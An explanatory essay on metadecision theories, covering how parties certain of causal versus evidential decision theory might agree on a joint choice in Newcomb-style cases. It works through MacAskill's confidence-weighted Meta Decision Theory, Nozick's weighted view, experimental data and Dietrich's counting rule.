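# Metadecision theories: how agents who disagree about decision theory might choose a shared procedure

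## What a metadecision theory is, and which theories disagree

A metadecision theory is a rule for deciding what to do when decision theories conflict. The conflicting theories, called first-order decision theories, each start from an agent's beliefs and values and pick out which of the available options are rational. Philosophers have developed several, and the leading ones agree about most everyday choices. They disagree mainly when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. In those cases, a person who cannot tell which theory is right has a problem that none of the theories solves on its own. So do two people, firms or states that are each sure of a different theory but have to act together.

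### Expected value and the meaning of "if"

Most decision theories begin from expected value. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total.

The probabilities are the difficult part, because an act can change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. He needs the probability of passing if he studies and the probability of passing if he does not. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the "if" in these probabilities.

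Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A, is the probability of A and S together divided by the probability of A. Writing V for value:

Evidential expected value of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × V(A and S)

The agent chooses the act with the highest sum, which is the act that would be the best news. This works well for the student, because learning that he had studied would be good news about the exam.

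Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the observation that good news and good effects can separate. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. A causal theorist wants the influence only. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent considers every hypothesis K about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Her act cannot change which of these hypotheses is true, so she gives each its plain probability:

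Causal expected value of A = the sum, over all hypotheses K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reduce the difference between EDT and CDT to a single operator. An EDT agent computes expected utility given that the decision is d, while a CDT agent computes it given that something outside sets the decision to d. Setting the decision from outside cuts its link to whatever in the agent's character normally produces it, so she can't infer from the decision what other people had guessed about her character.

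A more recent rival is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will show the same answer for that sum, though neither affects the other. An accurate predictor works something like the second calculator, so an FDT agent treats the prediction as depending on her decision. She does not treat every correlation this way. If a gene merely correlates with a habit, she ignores it, as a CDT agent would, because the gene computes nothing. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent selects a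 rule for deciding rather than a single act, and counts logical as well as physical consequences. On their account, she also evaluates the rule without taking into account what she has observed, a feature known as updatelessness.

Other rules depart from expected value. Under maxmin, an agent ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Risk-weighted utility uses probabilities but lets her give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Disagreement about risk is therefore separate from disagreement about causes, and two causal theorists may still need a way to settle what to do.

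### Moral Newcomb

The standard case that separates CDT from EDT is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues replace the money in the original's boxes with medicine and call the result Moral Newcomb.

An open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A closed box holds ten doses or none. The agent may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. If she foresaw one-boxing, she put ten doses in the closed box, and if she foresaw two-boxing she left it empty. MacAskill and colleagues describe her only as highly reliable. A reliability of 99%, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for the version with money, makes the sums definite. With each dose saving one life, the outcomes are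 these:

| | Closed box holds ten doses | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

One-boxing is strong evidence that the closed box is full, so its expected value under EDT is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 doses. Two-boxing is equally strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 doses. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore better by 8.8 doses.

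On the causal calculation, the predictor's reliability doesn't affect which option is better. Let p be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. Nothing she does now can alter its contents, so p is the same in both rows of the table. One-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 11p + 1(1 − p), or 10p + 1, so two-boxing is better by exactly one dose whatever p is. This argument has the same form as the student's bad argument against studying, but a causal theorist accepts this one because taking the second box, unlike studying, has no influence on which column the agent is in.

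Now suppose a hospital committee has two parties and must give a single answer about the boxes. The causal party is certain of CDT, and the evidential party is certain of EDT. Both want to save as many lives as possible, and both accept the same table and the same figure for the predictor's reliability. Further evidence about the disease or the predictor would not resolve their disagreement, because they do not disagree about either. The stakes are 8.8 doses under one theory and 1 dose under the other, but whether a dose of evidential expected value can be weighed directly against a dose of causal expected value is a separate question.

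Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would readily bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, because the commitment would then cause the box to be full. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal theorists can hold that cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational even though one-boxing itself is not. The two parties would therefore have agreed at once if they had met early enough, but in Moral Newcomb the predictor has already made her forecast.

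The record of past cases would not settle the matter, because the two parties interpret it differently. Suppose a hundred committees one-box and a hundred two-box. On average, the one-boxers save 990 people and the two-boxers save 110. The evidential party takes this as the plainest possible argument for one-boxing. The causal party replies that each one-boxing committee left a dose behind, and that with the boxes filled as they were, those committees could have saved an average of 1,090. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and their good fortune is no reason to imitate them.

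Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this begs the question. They concede that somebody can always construct a case that rewards a silly rule, such as picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But that rule does badly almost everywhere else, which is an independent reason to call it irrational, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is what is in dispute. They add that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides. They seem right that the charge of irrationality needs support from elsewhere. But their reply does not show that 990 against 110 is the right comparison, and the causal party can still prefer to compare 1,090 with 990.

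### How the theories line up

An FDT agent one-boxes in Moral Newcomb, with the same figures as the EDT agent, 9.9 for one-boxing and 1.1 for two-boxing. But EDT and FDT don't always agree. MacDermott and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares between them work through four cases in which different sets of theories agree.

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two agents who reason identically must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the imaginary world of the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking does not cause cancer. *Transparent Newcomb* is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if she expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

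| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

In the smoking case, the FDT agent agrees with the CDT agent because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her choice. In Transparent Newcomb, she is the only one of the three who takes just one box. The EDT agent takes both because she can already see what is in them, so her choice gives her no new evidence about their contents. In a group with all three agents, the majority would therefore change from case to case.

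These are the textbook verdicts, but each name covers a family of views. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refinements of EDT under which the agent smokes and also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In it, Abram Demski maintains that EDT and CDT agree about smoking, and the participants do not settle whether FDT has to be updateless. Bensinger remarks that people in the institute's circle might count about eight decision theories where a philosopher would count two. Verdicts matter more than labels for a joint rule, and parties who share a label may still need one.

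### How live the disagreement is

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, included Newcomb's problem in its latest survey of professional philosophers, in 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 philosophers answered the question: 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two, and 31% gave some other answer (a few people endorsed more than one). The other 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

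Specialists are less evenly divided. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample chose two boxes and 21% chose one, or about 35 people against 10. The sample is very small, and these choices don't show which theory each person holds, since supporters of FDT one-box and some evidentialists two-box. Still, specialists continue to disagree half a century after Nozick's paper. MacAskill and colleagues infer that nobody should be anywhere near certain of CDT while well-informed theorists still endorse EDT. The committee example nevertheless idealises its two parties as certain, in order to separate the difficulty of acting together from the difficulty of making up one's own mind.

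### Three uses of the term

Writers use "metadecision theory", also spelt "meta-decision theory" and "meta decision theory", for more than one thing.

Metadecision theory is best known as a way for a single agent to choose when she is unsure which first-order decision theory is right. The leading example is the philosopher William MacAskill's Meta Decision Theory, in which the agent weights each option's value under each theory by her confidence in that theory.

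Another use of the term concerns computation. Deliberating takes time and processing power, and an agent may have to decide how much of each to use on a choice. The forum essay *Making decisions in a real computer*, which takes the term from MacAskill, considers a network connection that carries ten billion bits a second. A processor that executes 300 billion instructions a second has only thirty instructions for each bit, far too few for a serious calculation of expected utility. The question is then whether to give control of the connection to a fast program that merely copies data or a slower one that sends the important data first. The essay extends this to decision theories, which are also programs once implemented, and proposes giving control to whichever is likely to yield the most utility.

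Research on human cognition uses similar terms. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* describes models in which a "meta-decision" selects between relying on past experience, which takes little effort, and planning, which takes more. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* tests related ideas, called rational metareasoning, by studying how long players think about a move. The agents in this work are short of time, but they need not be uncertain about what makes a choice rational.

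The third use, the one that fits the committee, is a rule for several parties who hold different decision theories but must act as one. No text appears to set out this use under the name, however it is spelled. Proposals for such a rule come from neighbouring fields: normative uncertainty (what to do when unsure which norms are correct), social choice theory (how to combine many people's rankings into one), and bargaining theory.

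*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* is perhaps the closest to a direct treatment. It considers AI systems that follow incompatible norms for resolving bargaining problems. These systems disagree about how to select among outcomes that would benefit everyone, much as states disagree about what a fair climate agreement would be. The causal and evidential parties, by contrast, rank the outcomes identically but disagree about how an act bears on which outcome they will get.

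A rule for one unsure agent also doesn't carry over to the committee without further argument. An agent who is 70% confident in CDT and 30% confident in EDT can use her own confidence levels as weights. The committee has no such levels of its own, because the causal party is fully confident in CDT and the evidential party is fully confident in EDT. A fifty-fifty average would represent a state of mind that neither party is in. An unsure agent can also adopt a rule without anyone else's consent.

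### What a joint rule would have to do

A rule that both parties could adopt would have to meet three conditions.

A metadecision theory must give an answer even when the parties' theories disagree. For the committee, leaving both boxes shut is also a choice, and it saves no lives. A rule that told the parties to act only where their theories agree would be fair, but it would give them no guidance in the cases where they wanted a rule.

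A metadecision theory must be acceptable to each party by its own standards. The causal party should be able to endorse the rule using causal reasoning, and the evidential party using evidential reasoning. "Always follow CDT" always gives an answer but does not meet this requirement, at least if the evidential party gets nothing in return for accepting it.

It must also not presuppose one party's theory. This is harder than it looks, because neutral wording can hide a partisan assumption. For example, "adopt the rule that will save the most lives" can be read in two ways. If it means the rule whose adoption now would *cause* the most lives to be saved, it favours two-boxing, since the closed box is already full or empty. If it means the rule whose followers turn out to save the most, it favours one-boxing. More abstract standards may not help. The forum discussion *Splitting Decision Theories*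 gives the example of two requirements that both seem desirable but, according to the discussion, contradict each other. One is that impossible outcomes should be irrelevant to a choice. The other is that a theory should be reflectively stable, so that an agent who follows it would not want to swap it for another. Parties who cannot agree on the standard would then need a further rule for choosing standards, which threatens a regress.

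A coin toss shows how the conditions interact. It gives an answer and favors neither theory. To test whether it is acceptable, suppose that both boxes stay shut if the parties fail to agree, and that the predictor foresees the toss as reliably as she foresees a choice. The evidential party values the toss at half of 9.9 plus half of 1.1, which is 5.5 doses. The causal party values it at 10p + 0.5 doses. Both therefore prefer the toss to getting nothing. Each would still rather have its own way, which the evidential party values at 4.4 doses more than the toss and the causal party at half a dose more.

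## Weighing the theories by confidence and stakes

MacAskill's Meta Decision Theory treats an agent's doubt about decision theories in the same way as her doubt about whether it will rain. MacAskill circulated the idea in 2013. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis, works it out at length, and MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, presents it as a journal article. Writing C(D) for the agent's credence (her degree of confidence) in decision theory D, and V_D(A) for the value of act A under that theory:

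Meta expected value of A = the sum, over all decision theories D, of C(D) × V_D(A)

The agent chooses the act with the highest sum. In Moral Newcomb, let c be her credence in EDT and 1 − c her credence in CDT. As before, p is her probability that the closed box is full.

One-boxing: c × 9.9 + (1 − c) × 10p

Two-boxing: c × 1.1 + (1 − c) × (10p + 1)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives 8.8c − (1 − c), or 9.8c − 1, and the unknown p cancels. One-boxing has the higher value when c is greater than 1/9.8, or about 10.2%, so an agent who is almost 90% confident in CDT should still leave the extra dose behind. Adding evidential doses to causal doses assumes a common scale. MacAskill takes this scale from the many ordinary choices in which the two theories assign the same values.

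The threshold depends on how many times as much money the closed box may hold as the open one. If that ratio is r and the predictor is 99% reliable, the threshold is 1/(0.98r).

| Closed box compared with open box | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 51% |
| 10 times (Moral Newcomb) | 10.2% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times (the usual money version) | 0.1% |

The forum post *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* concludes that "would you one-box?" and "does the best theory recommend one-boxing?" are separate questions. A person who gives one-boxing theories a 1 in 10 chance may one-box when the ratio of the stakes is 1,000 to 1 and two-box when it is 2 to 1. In Moral Newcomb, her confidence would fall just short of what one-boxing requires. The post cites a survey of philosophers in which two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by 2.85 to 1. Someone whose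 confidence matched that split would be far below the 1,000 to 1 needed to justify two-boxing in the usual version.

MacAskill uses the same arithmetic against EDT. A fair comparison of the theories needs a case where the stakes are equal, such as one with a predictor who never errs, $10 in the open box, and either $20 or nothing in the closed one. MacAskill, once a keen one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to one-box in that case. He starts to feel it only when the closed box may hold twenty times as much as the open one, which by the theory's formula corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5%.

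### Causal and evidential versions

The formula uses the credences the agent has before she acts. But an act can be evidence about which decision theory is true, so the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory recurs in choosing how to weight the theories. Under the causal version of Meta Decision Theory, the agent ignores such evidence because her choice has no effect on which theory is correct. Under the evidential version, she weights each theory by her credence in it given that she performs the act.

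The two versions almost never disagree, but they do in MacAskill's Meta Newcomb Problem. Sophie faces a closed box that may hold the means to save 2 million lives and an open box that may hold the means to save 1 million. She is almost certain that both are full, but two-boxing would make her almost certain that the closed one is empty. One-boxing is therefore worth about 2 million lives under either theory, while two-boxing is worth about 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT. She has 51% credence in EDT. She also thinks that what typical people do in such cases is good evidence about which theory is right, and that she is typical, so her credence in EDT will rise to 52% if she one-boxes and fall to 40% if she two-boxes.

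Under the causal version, two-boxing scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, slightly less than the 2 for one-boxing, so this version favours one-boxing. Under the evidential version, two-boxing scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so this version favours two-boxing, and agents who follow it foreseeably save fewer lives. Evidential theorists usually cite one-boxers' better results as a reason to prefer EDT. MacAskill concludes that they cannot make the same argument for the evidential version of the meta-theory, and that this at least slightly weakens the argument for EDT itself.

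### Three arguments for hedging

Meta Decision Theory is one way of hedging, which means letting both stakes and confidence affect the choice. MacAskill and colleagues give three arguments for hedging in general that rely on the cases below. The predictor is 99% reliable in the cases with money and never errs in the cases with cures.

| Case | Open box | Closed box, if full | Stakes under EDT | Stakes under CDT |
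|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost Equal Amounts | $980,000 | $1 million | none | $980,000 |
| Empty Box | nothing | $1 million | $980,000 | none |
| High-Stakes Predictor I | a stick of gum | a million cures | a million lives, less the gum | a stick of gum |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | a million cures | a million cures and a stick of gum | a stick of gum | a million lives |

The argument from dominance uses the two cases with money. In Almost Equal Amounts, both options have an evidential expected value of $990,000. An agent who is 90% confident in EDT loses nothing under that theory by two-boxing, while under CDT she would forgo $980,000 by one-boxing, so it seems clear that she should two-box. In Empty Box, it likewise seems that an agent who is 90% confident in CDT should one-box, because she loses nothing under CDT and gains a great deal if EDT is right. Neither first-order theory supports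 both verdicts, because under each theory the two options are equally good in one of the cases. So there must be some sense of "ought" that takes account of an agent's doubts about decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the argument shows no more than this. An agent who always followed her favourite theory, and consulted the other only to break ties, would make both choices without weighing large stakes against small ones.

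The argument from stakes sensitivity is meant to close that gap. In High-Stakes Predictor I, most readers will probably feel that it is foolish to risk a million lives for a stick of gum, so the agent should one-box. In High-Stakes Predictor II, it seems equally foolish to give up a million cures for gum, so she should two-box. But EDT favours one-boxing in both cases, and CDT favours two-boxing in both. An agent who is unsure which theory is right and hedges between them will one-box in the first case and two-box in the second, as these intuitions recommend.

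These intuitions may instead arise because readers find it hard to believe that a predictor never errs and that nothing in the present can affect its forecast. If they suspect even slightly that the choice itself fills the box, one-boxing is best in High-Stakes Predictor I under CDT as well. MacAskill replies that the intuitions survive when ten thousand children's lives replace the gum. The suspicion would then have to exceed about 1% to make one-boxing best under CDT, so it is harder to explain the intuitions this way. The reply works less well for High-Stakes Predictor II. With those stakes, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value only if the predictor is right more than 99.5% of the time, so a reader who imagines a 1% error rate will two-box under plain EDT, without any hedging.

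MacAskill's better reply, which doesn't rely on extreme cases, is that intuitions favour EDT more as the evidential stakes grow relative to the causal ones. In the smoking lesion problem, most people think the agent should smoke, as CDT recommends. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is nearly sure that he is not one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT favours pressing, but most people think he shouldn't. MacAskill estimates the ratio of evidential to causal stakes by asking how large a risk of actually causing the bad outcome the agent would accept. He gets about 10 to 1 for smoking, 99 to 1 for the usual Newcomb's problem and more than 99 to 1 for the button. However, these estimates rest on his own sense of what people would risk, and they cover only three cases.

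The remaining argument concerns paying for information. Before choosing in Moral Newcomb, the agent can pay $5 for a book brought by time machine from the year 10,000, containing a proof of the correct decision theory that everyone by then accepts. Under EDT, buying the book and then one-boxing is $5 worse than just one-boxing, and under CDT the same is true of two-boxing. So if the agent ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, she ought not to buy the book. MacAskill and colleagues think declining to buy it would be reckless with so many lives at stake.

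Meta Decision Theory does not obviously do better. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) tests the weighted sum on a case about attitudes to risk. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 units of utility or gamble it on a fair coin flip for a mug worth 96. She gives equal credence to expected utility theory and a risk-weighted theory that squares the probability of doing better, so a one-half chance of the mug counts for only a quarter of its value. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct before she chooses.

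| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then follow its answer | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Asking the free oracle ranks last in the average because the average includes each theory's valuation of situations in which that theory is false and Rita acts on its rival. Russell considers a variant that counts a theory's valuation only on the assumption that the theory is correct. Asking is then worth half of 48 plus half of 32, which is 40, and ranks first.

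The same thing happens with the book in Moral Newcomb. For an agent with equal credence in the two theories, buying it amounts to an even chance of one-boxing or two-boxing. Under the plain weighted sum, that is 1.95 doses worse than one-boxing without the book. Under Russell's variant, reading the book is half a dose better than one-boxing and easily worth $5. So the argument supports taking one's uncertainty into account but counts against the simplest formula for doing so. The variant also has a drawback, since Russell shows that always wanting to know the answers to normative questions is, in general, inconsistent with always wanting to know the answers to empirical ones.

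### Whether people's choices follow the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues add an empirical claim to the argument from stakes sensitivity. In a study they ran with others, people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They report only the direction of the effect and give no sample size, prizes, percentages or reference to a publication.

Even a large effect would not prove that people hedge between decision theories. Someone who is sure of EDT but thinks the predictor is right with probability q should one-box if (2q − 1) × r is greater than 1. When the closed box may hold three times as much as the open one, q has to exceed two thirds, but when it may hold a thousand times as much, q only has to exceed 0.5005. She will therefore one-box more readily as r rises, although she has no doubts about decision theory. To show that people hedge, an experiment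 would have to measure what they believe about the predictor as well as vary the prizes.

Other experiments suggest how much those beliefs matter. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews earlier ones in which most people chose one box: 74% of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1974, 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 study, and 65% of 40 participants in a 1992 study by Shafir and Tversky. The paper then reports two new studies, one with a majority for one-boxing and the other with a majority for two-boxing. It attributes the difference to the second of these doing more to rule out the idea that a choice can affect an earlier prediction. If people suspect such an effect, that could explain the High-Stakes intuitions without hedging. The prizes in these experiments can also be too small to matter. In Shafir and Tversky's study, the sure box held 20 points and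 the other held either 250 or nothing. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that with only about a dollar at stake, participants may have cared about something other than the money.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used real payments of $1 in the sure box and $3 or nothing in the other. Between 41% and 45% of participants one-boxed when they believed that an AI system had predicted their choice. When they believed that a random device had filled the box, between 15% and 26% still one-boxed, although both theories then favour two-boxing. These results show how loosely people's choices may follow either theory. In the AI conditions where Naito and Shirado measured beliefs, participants put the system's accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. With these prizes, one-boxing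 has the higher evidential expected value only if accuracy is above 67%, so at the average estimate both theories, and any mixture of them, favoured two-boxing. The experiment doesn't test stakes sensitivity, because the prizes stayed the same throughout.

In an informal poll, most one-boxers seem to have been convinced of their choice rather than hedging. A 2012 survey of readers of the forum LessWrong had found that 61% chose one box and 7% chose two. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* asks whether they were allowing for uncertainty about decision theory. When its author polled readers on their confidence, a majority were at least 99% confident in one-boxing and 77% were at least 80% confident. The post calls this a weak test.

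### What the weights measure

Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem, had already noticed that intuitions about it vary with the stakes. His book *The Nature of Rationality*, which Schmidtz and Wright (2008) date to 1993 in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, proposes a weighted sum much like MacAskill's. Nozick's weights measure the force that causal and evidential reasoning each properly have, not uncertainty about which is correct. He thinks both are legitimate and neither is adequate alone, so an agent who knew everything about rationality would still use both. His view is therefore a first-order theory that rivals CDT and EDT, while Meta Decision Theory is for agents who do not know which of them is true.

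MacAskill objects that Nozick doesn't explain why the weights should take one value rather than another, whereas credences are weights that the agent already has. He also objects that Nozick doesn't explain why the two kinds of value should be added together, whereas addition is natural if the sum is an expectation. Finally, he thinks Nozick's view misdescribes the Four-Box Predictor case, in which an agent faces both High-Stakes problems at once. CDT favours taking all four boxes, and EDT favours taking only the two closed ones. It seems sensible to take both closed boxes and the open box with a million cures, and to leave the gum, but neither theory ranks this option best. MacAskill says that the agent ought, in one sense, to do what the true theory recommends and ought, in another sense, to play safe. On Nozick's view, playing safe is simply correct, and CDT and EDT are both wrong.

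Nozick's view, though, avoids a regress that threatens Meta Decision Theory. If the weights do not express doubt, there is no further question about how to weigh one's doubts about them, as there is in Meta Decision Theory.

Yudkowsky raised a different doubt when MacAskill described the theory online in 2013, asking whether it did anything that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, did not. MacAskill answered that updateless decision theory is a first-order theory, while Meta Decision Theory extends such theories to cover uncertainty about them, so it could have an updateless version too. The verdicts also differ, since an agent who hedges will sometimes one-box and sometimes two-box as the contents of the boxes change. This answers the question as Yudkowsky put it, but an agent certain of updateless decision theory does not need the extension.

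Yudkowsky also asked whether a theory on which the stakes are astronomical would determine the agent's choice, however little she believes it. MacAskill accepted that this is a general problem for weighing theories by stakes, and suggested that anyone who solves it by limiting value at the first level should also limit value at the level above.

### From credences to weights for parties

To apply MacAskill's formula to the committee, one would replace the agent's credence in EDT with a weight w for the evidential party, and give the causal party the rest:

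Joint value of A = w × (evidential expected value of A) + (1 − w) × (causal expected value of A)

The arithmetic is unchanged. With equal weights, one-boxing beats two-boxing by 3.9 doses, and two-boxing wins only if w, the weight on evidential theory, is below 10.2%. If each committee member counts equally, one evidential member can outweigh eight causal ones, because one ninth is about 11%.

The reason for hedging applies less easily to disagreeing parties. An unsure agent hedges because the theory with the higher stakes might be true, but the causal party is certain that it is false. That party therefore regards the 8.8 doses on the evidential side as the product of a mistake, which should count for nothing whatever weight they are given.

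When two parties are each certain of their own theory, the dominance argument holds up best of the three. In Almost Equal Amounts, only the causal party has a preference, so the committee can two-box without anyone objecting. In Empty Box, only the evidential party has one, so the committee can one-box. This requires no weights, but it covers only cases in which one party has nothing at stake. Intuitions about the High-Stakes cases lose their force, because a party that is certain of its theory will dismiss a contrary intuition as an error. Neither party would pay to read the book from the future itself, but each might pay for the other to read it. If a coin toss would otherwise settle who decides, they would buy the book together, because each is sure it would correct the other.

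Parties who are certain of their theory therefore need some other reason to accept weights. Respect for people who disagree is an obvious candidate, but it is a reason to stop being certain, because disagreement from equally informed and careful people is some evidence of a mistake. If the causal party's confidence in CDT fell only to 85%, it would one-box in Moral Newcomb by its own calculation, and the committee would agree without any weights. Weights would still be useful where the parties had moved closer together but not close enough to agree. They should then reflect how reliable each party is likely to be, so they need not be equal. This argument does not help with a party that has considered the disagreement and remains certain.

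Giving the parties equal standing does not require any of them to doubt their own theory. The evidential party's theory would get weight because its supporters belong to the committee and are bound by its decisions, whether or not the other members find the theory plausible. This seems a better fit for parties that are certain, but it does not settle whether weights should go to members or to theories. If they go to theories, a party could gain influence by splitting its view into two slightly different ones. Equal standing also does not require a weighted sum. Tossing a coin or taking turns would treat the parties as equals too, and neither requires a common scale.

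The causal party could also object that equal weights do not give it equal influence. With a predictor who is 99% reliable, equal weights produce one-boxing whenever the closed box may hold more than about twice as much as the open one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the stakes for EDT are much higher still if there are agents elsewhere whose choices are correlated with one's own. If they are right, the causal party would lose most of the decisions it cared about. Yudkowsky's worry about astronomical stakes is therefore more serious here than it was for a single agent, who at least thinks the theory dominating her choices might be true.

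Nozick's weights would also make the appeal to doubt unnecessary, because on his view both kinds of reasoning have real force. A committee that accepted this would have a principled reason to add the two values together. But both parties would first have to give up the view that their own theory is a complete account of rational choice, so Nozick's view would be a third theory they could disagree about.

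Each party may still accept weights because it does better with a joint rule than without one, even if it sees no merit in the other's theory. If deadlock leaves both boxes shut, the evidential party values even complete defeat at 1.1 doses, and the causal party values it at 10p doses, which is more than nothing unless the closed box is certainly empty. But this reasoning justifies almost any weights. Each party would rather accept a 1% weight for its own theory than deadlock, so the parties need some other basis, such as fairness or bargaining strength, for choosing a particular figure.

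Attention to stakes more clearly reduces what the parties give up to reach agreement when the committee expects a mixture of cases. Suppose it will face both High-Stakes problems. With equal weights, it would one-box where the open box holds gum and two-box where the open box holds cures. By its own reckoning, each party gives up one stick of gum compared with having its way throughout, and expects to save about half a million more lives than if a single coin toss settled who controlled both decisions. Neither has to doubt its theory or compare its stakes with the other's. Each only needs to see that it is conceding where it has little to lose. But a party that accepts weights for this reason wants only the pair of decisions they produce, and it would be just as content to agree on those decisions directly.

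## Agreeing on the decision instead of the procedure

People who disagree about decision procedures may still agree on which option to choose. In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005), Dietrich proposes a rule based on this possibility for groups whose members favour different voting procedures. Each member names the procedure she judges right. The group then works out what each named procedure selects in the case at hand and takes the option selected most often, so nobody has to give up her view about procedures.

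Let x be the group's profile, which lists everything the members put into the decision, such as their rankings of the candidates. A procedure turns a profile into an option, and f_i is the procedure that member i judges right. The legitimacy of an option y is then:

L(y) = the number of members i for whom f_i(x) = y

The group takes the option with the highest L and can break ties by lottery. Dietrich calls this the counting rule.

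In Dietrich's example, thirty people choose among four candidates. Ten favour plurality voting (the candidate with the most first places wins), ten favour the Borda count (each place in a ranking earns points) and ten favour the Hare system (the weakest candidate repeatedly drops out and those votes transfer). Given the rankings, candidate 1 wins under plurality voting and candidate 2 wins under the other two procedures. Candidate 2 therefore has a legitimacy of 20, the number of people whose favoured procedure selects that candidate, against 10 for candidate 1. Candidate 2 would still win, by 16 to 14, if 14 people favoured plurality voting and 8 favoured each of the others. But if this second group elected a procedure first, plurality voting would win and candidate 1 would be chosen. Dietrich is wary of electing procedures, partly because the election would need a procedure of its own.

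### The premise and the axioms

The rule rests on what Dietrich calls Procedural Autonomy, the premise that the group's own judgements about procedures should determine how its members' inputs become a decision. A group that wants a monarchy, for example, should get one. Dietrich assumes this premise without trying to prove it, but mentions some support for it. A group may refuse to follow a procedure it does not favour, and its members know the circumstances of their decision better than an outside theorist does. On the other hand, the members may be poor judges of procedures, or have no views about them beyond their own interests.

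The counting rule is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. Under Anonymous Procedure Submission, the decision doesn't depend on who named which procedure. Under Strict Monotonicity, if an option is among the winners and one more member switches to a procedure that selects it, that option becomes the sole winner. Neutrality, the most demanding axiom, has two requirements. The decision may depend only on what the named procedures select in this case, not on what kind of procedures they are. Swapping two options throughout must also swap them in the result.

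Dietrich proves that a rule covering every combination of profile and procedures satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is the counting rule. For the main step, suppose a rule chose y although more members' procedures selected z. If just enough of z's supporters switch to y for the two totals to swap, then y becomes the sole winner by Strict Monotonicity. But apart from which members support which option, the new situation is the old one with y and z swapped. By the other two axioms, z must have been the sole winner at the start, which contradicts the supposition.

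Neutrality is reasonable only if nobody can fairly tell from the content of the options which ones are close together. Dietrich calls this the unknown distance assumption and gives an example where it fails. Three people's procedures select building two houses, one house and no house, respectively. The counting rule gives a three-way tie, even though one house is the obvious compromise. With only two options, the assumption holds trivially because there are no distances to compare.

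### From voting procedures to decision theories

Dietrich writes about voting procedures, so applying the rule to decision theories is an extension, though formally a small one. The definition doesn't restrict what x contains, so x can describe a decision problem, including its options, its possible outcomes and the parties' shared beliefs and values. Then f_i is member i's decision theory, and L(y) is the number of members whose theory selects y.

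In the original setting, an election, L does not simply count votes, because a member may judge the Borda count right while knowing that her favourite candidate will lose under it. But the hospital committee's members all want to save lives, so each would vote for the option her theory selects. For them, the counting rule amounts to an ordinary vote on the boxes. The extension therefore justifies a familiar method more than it provides a new one.

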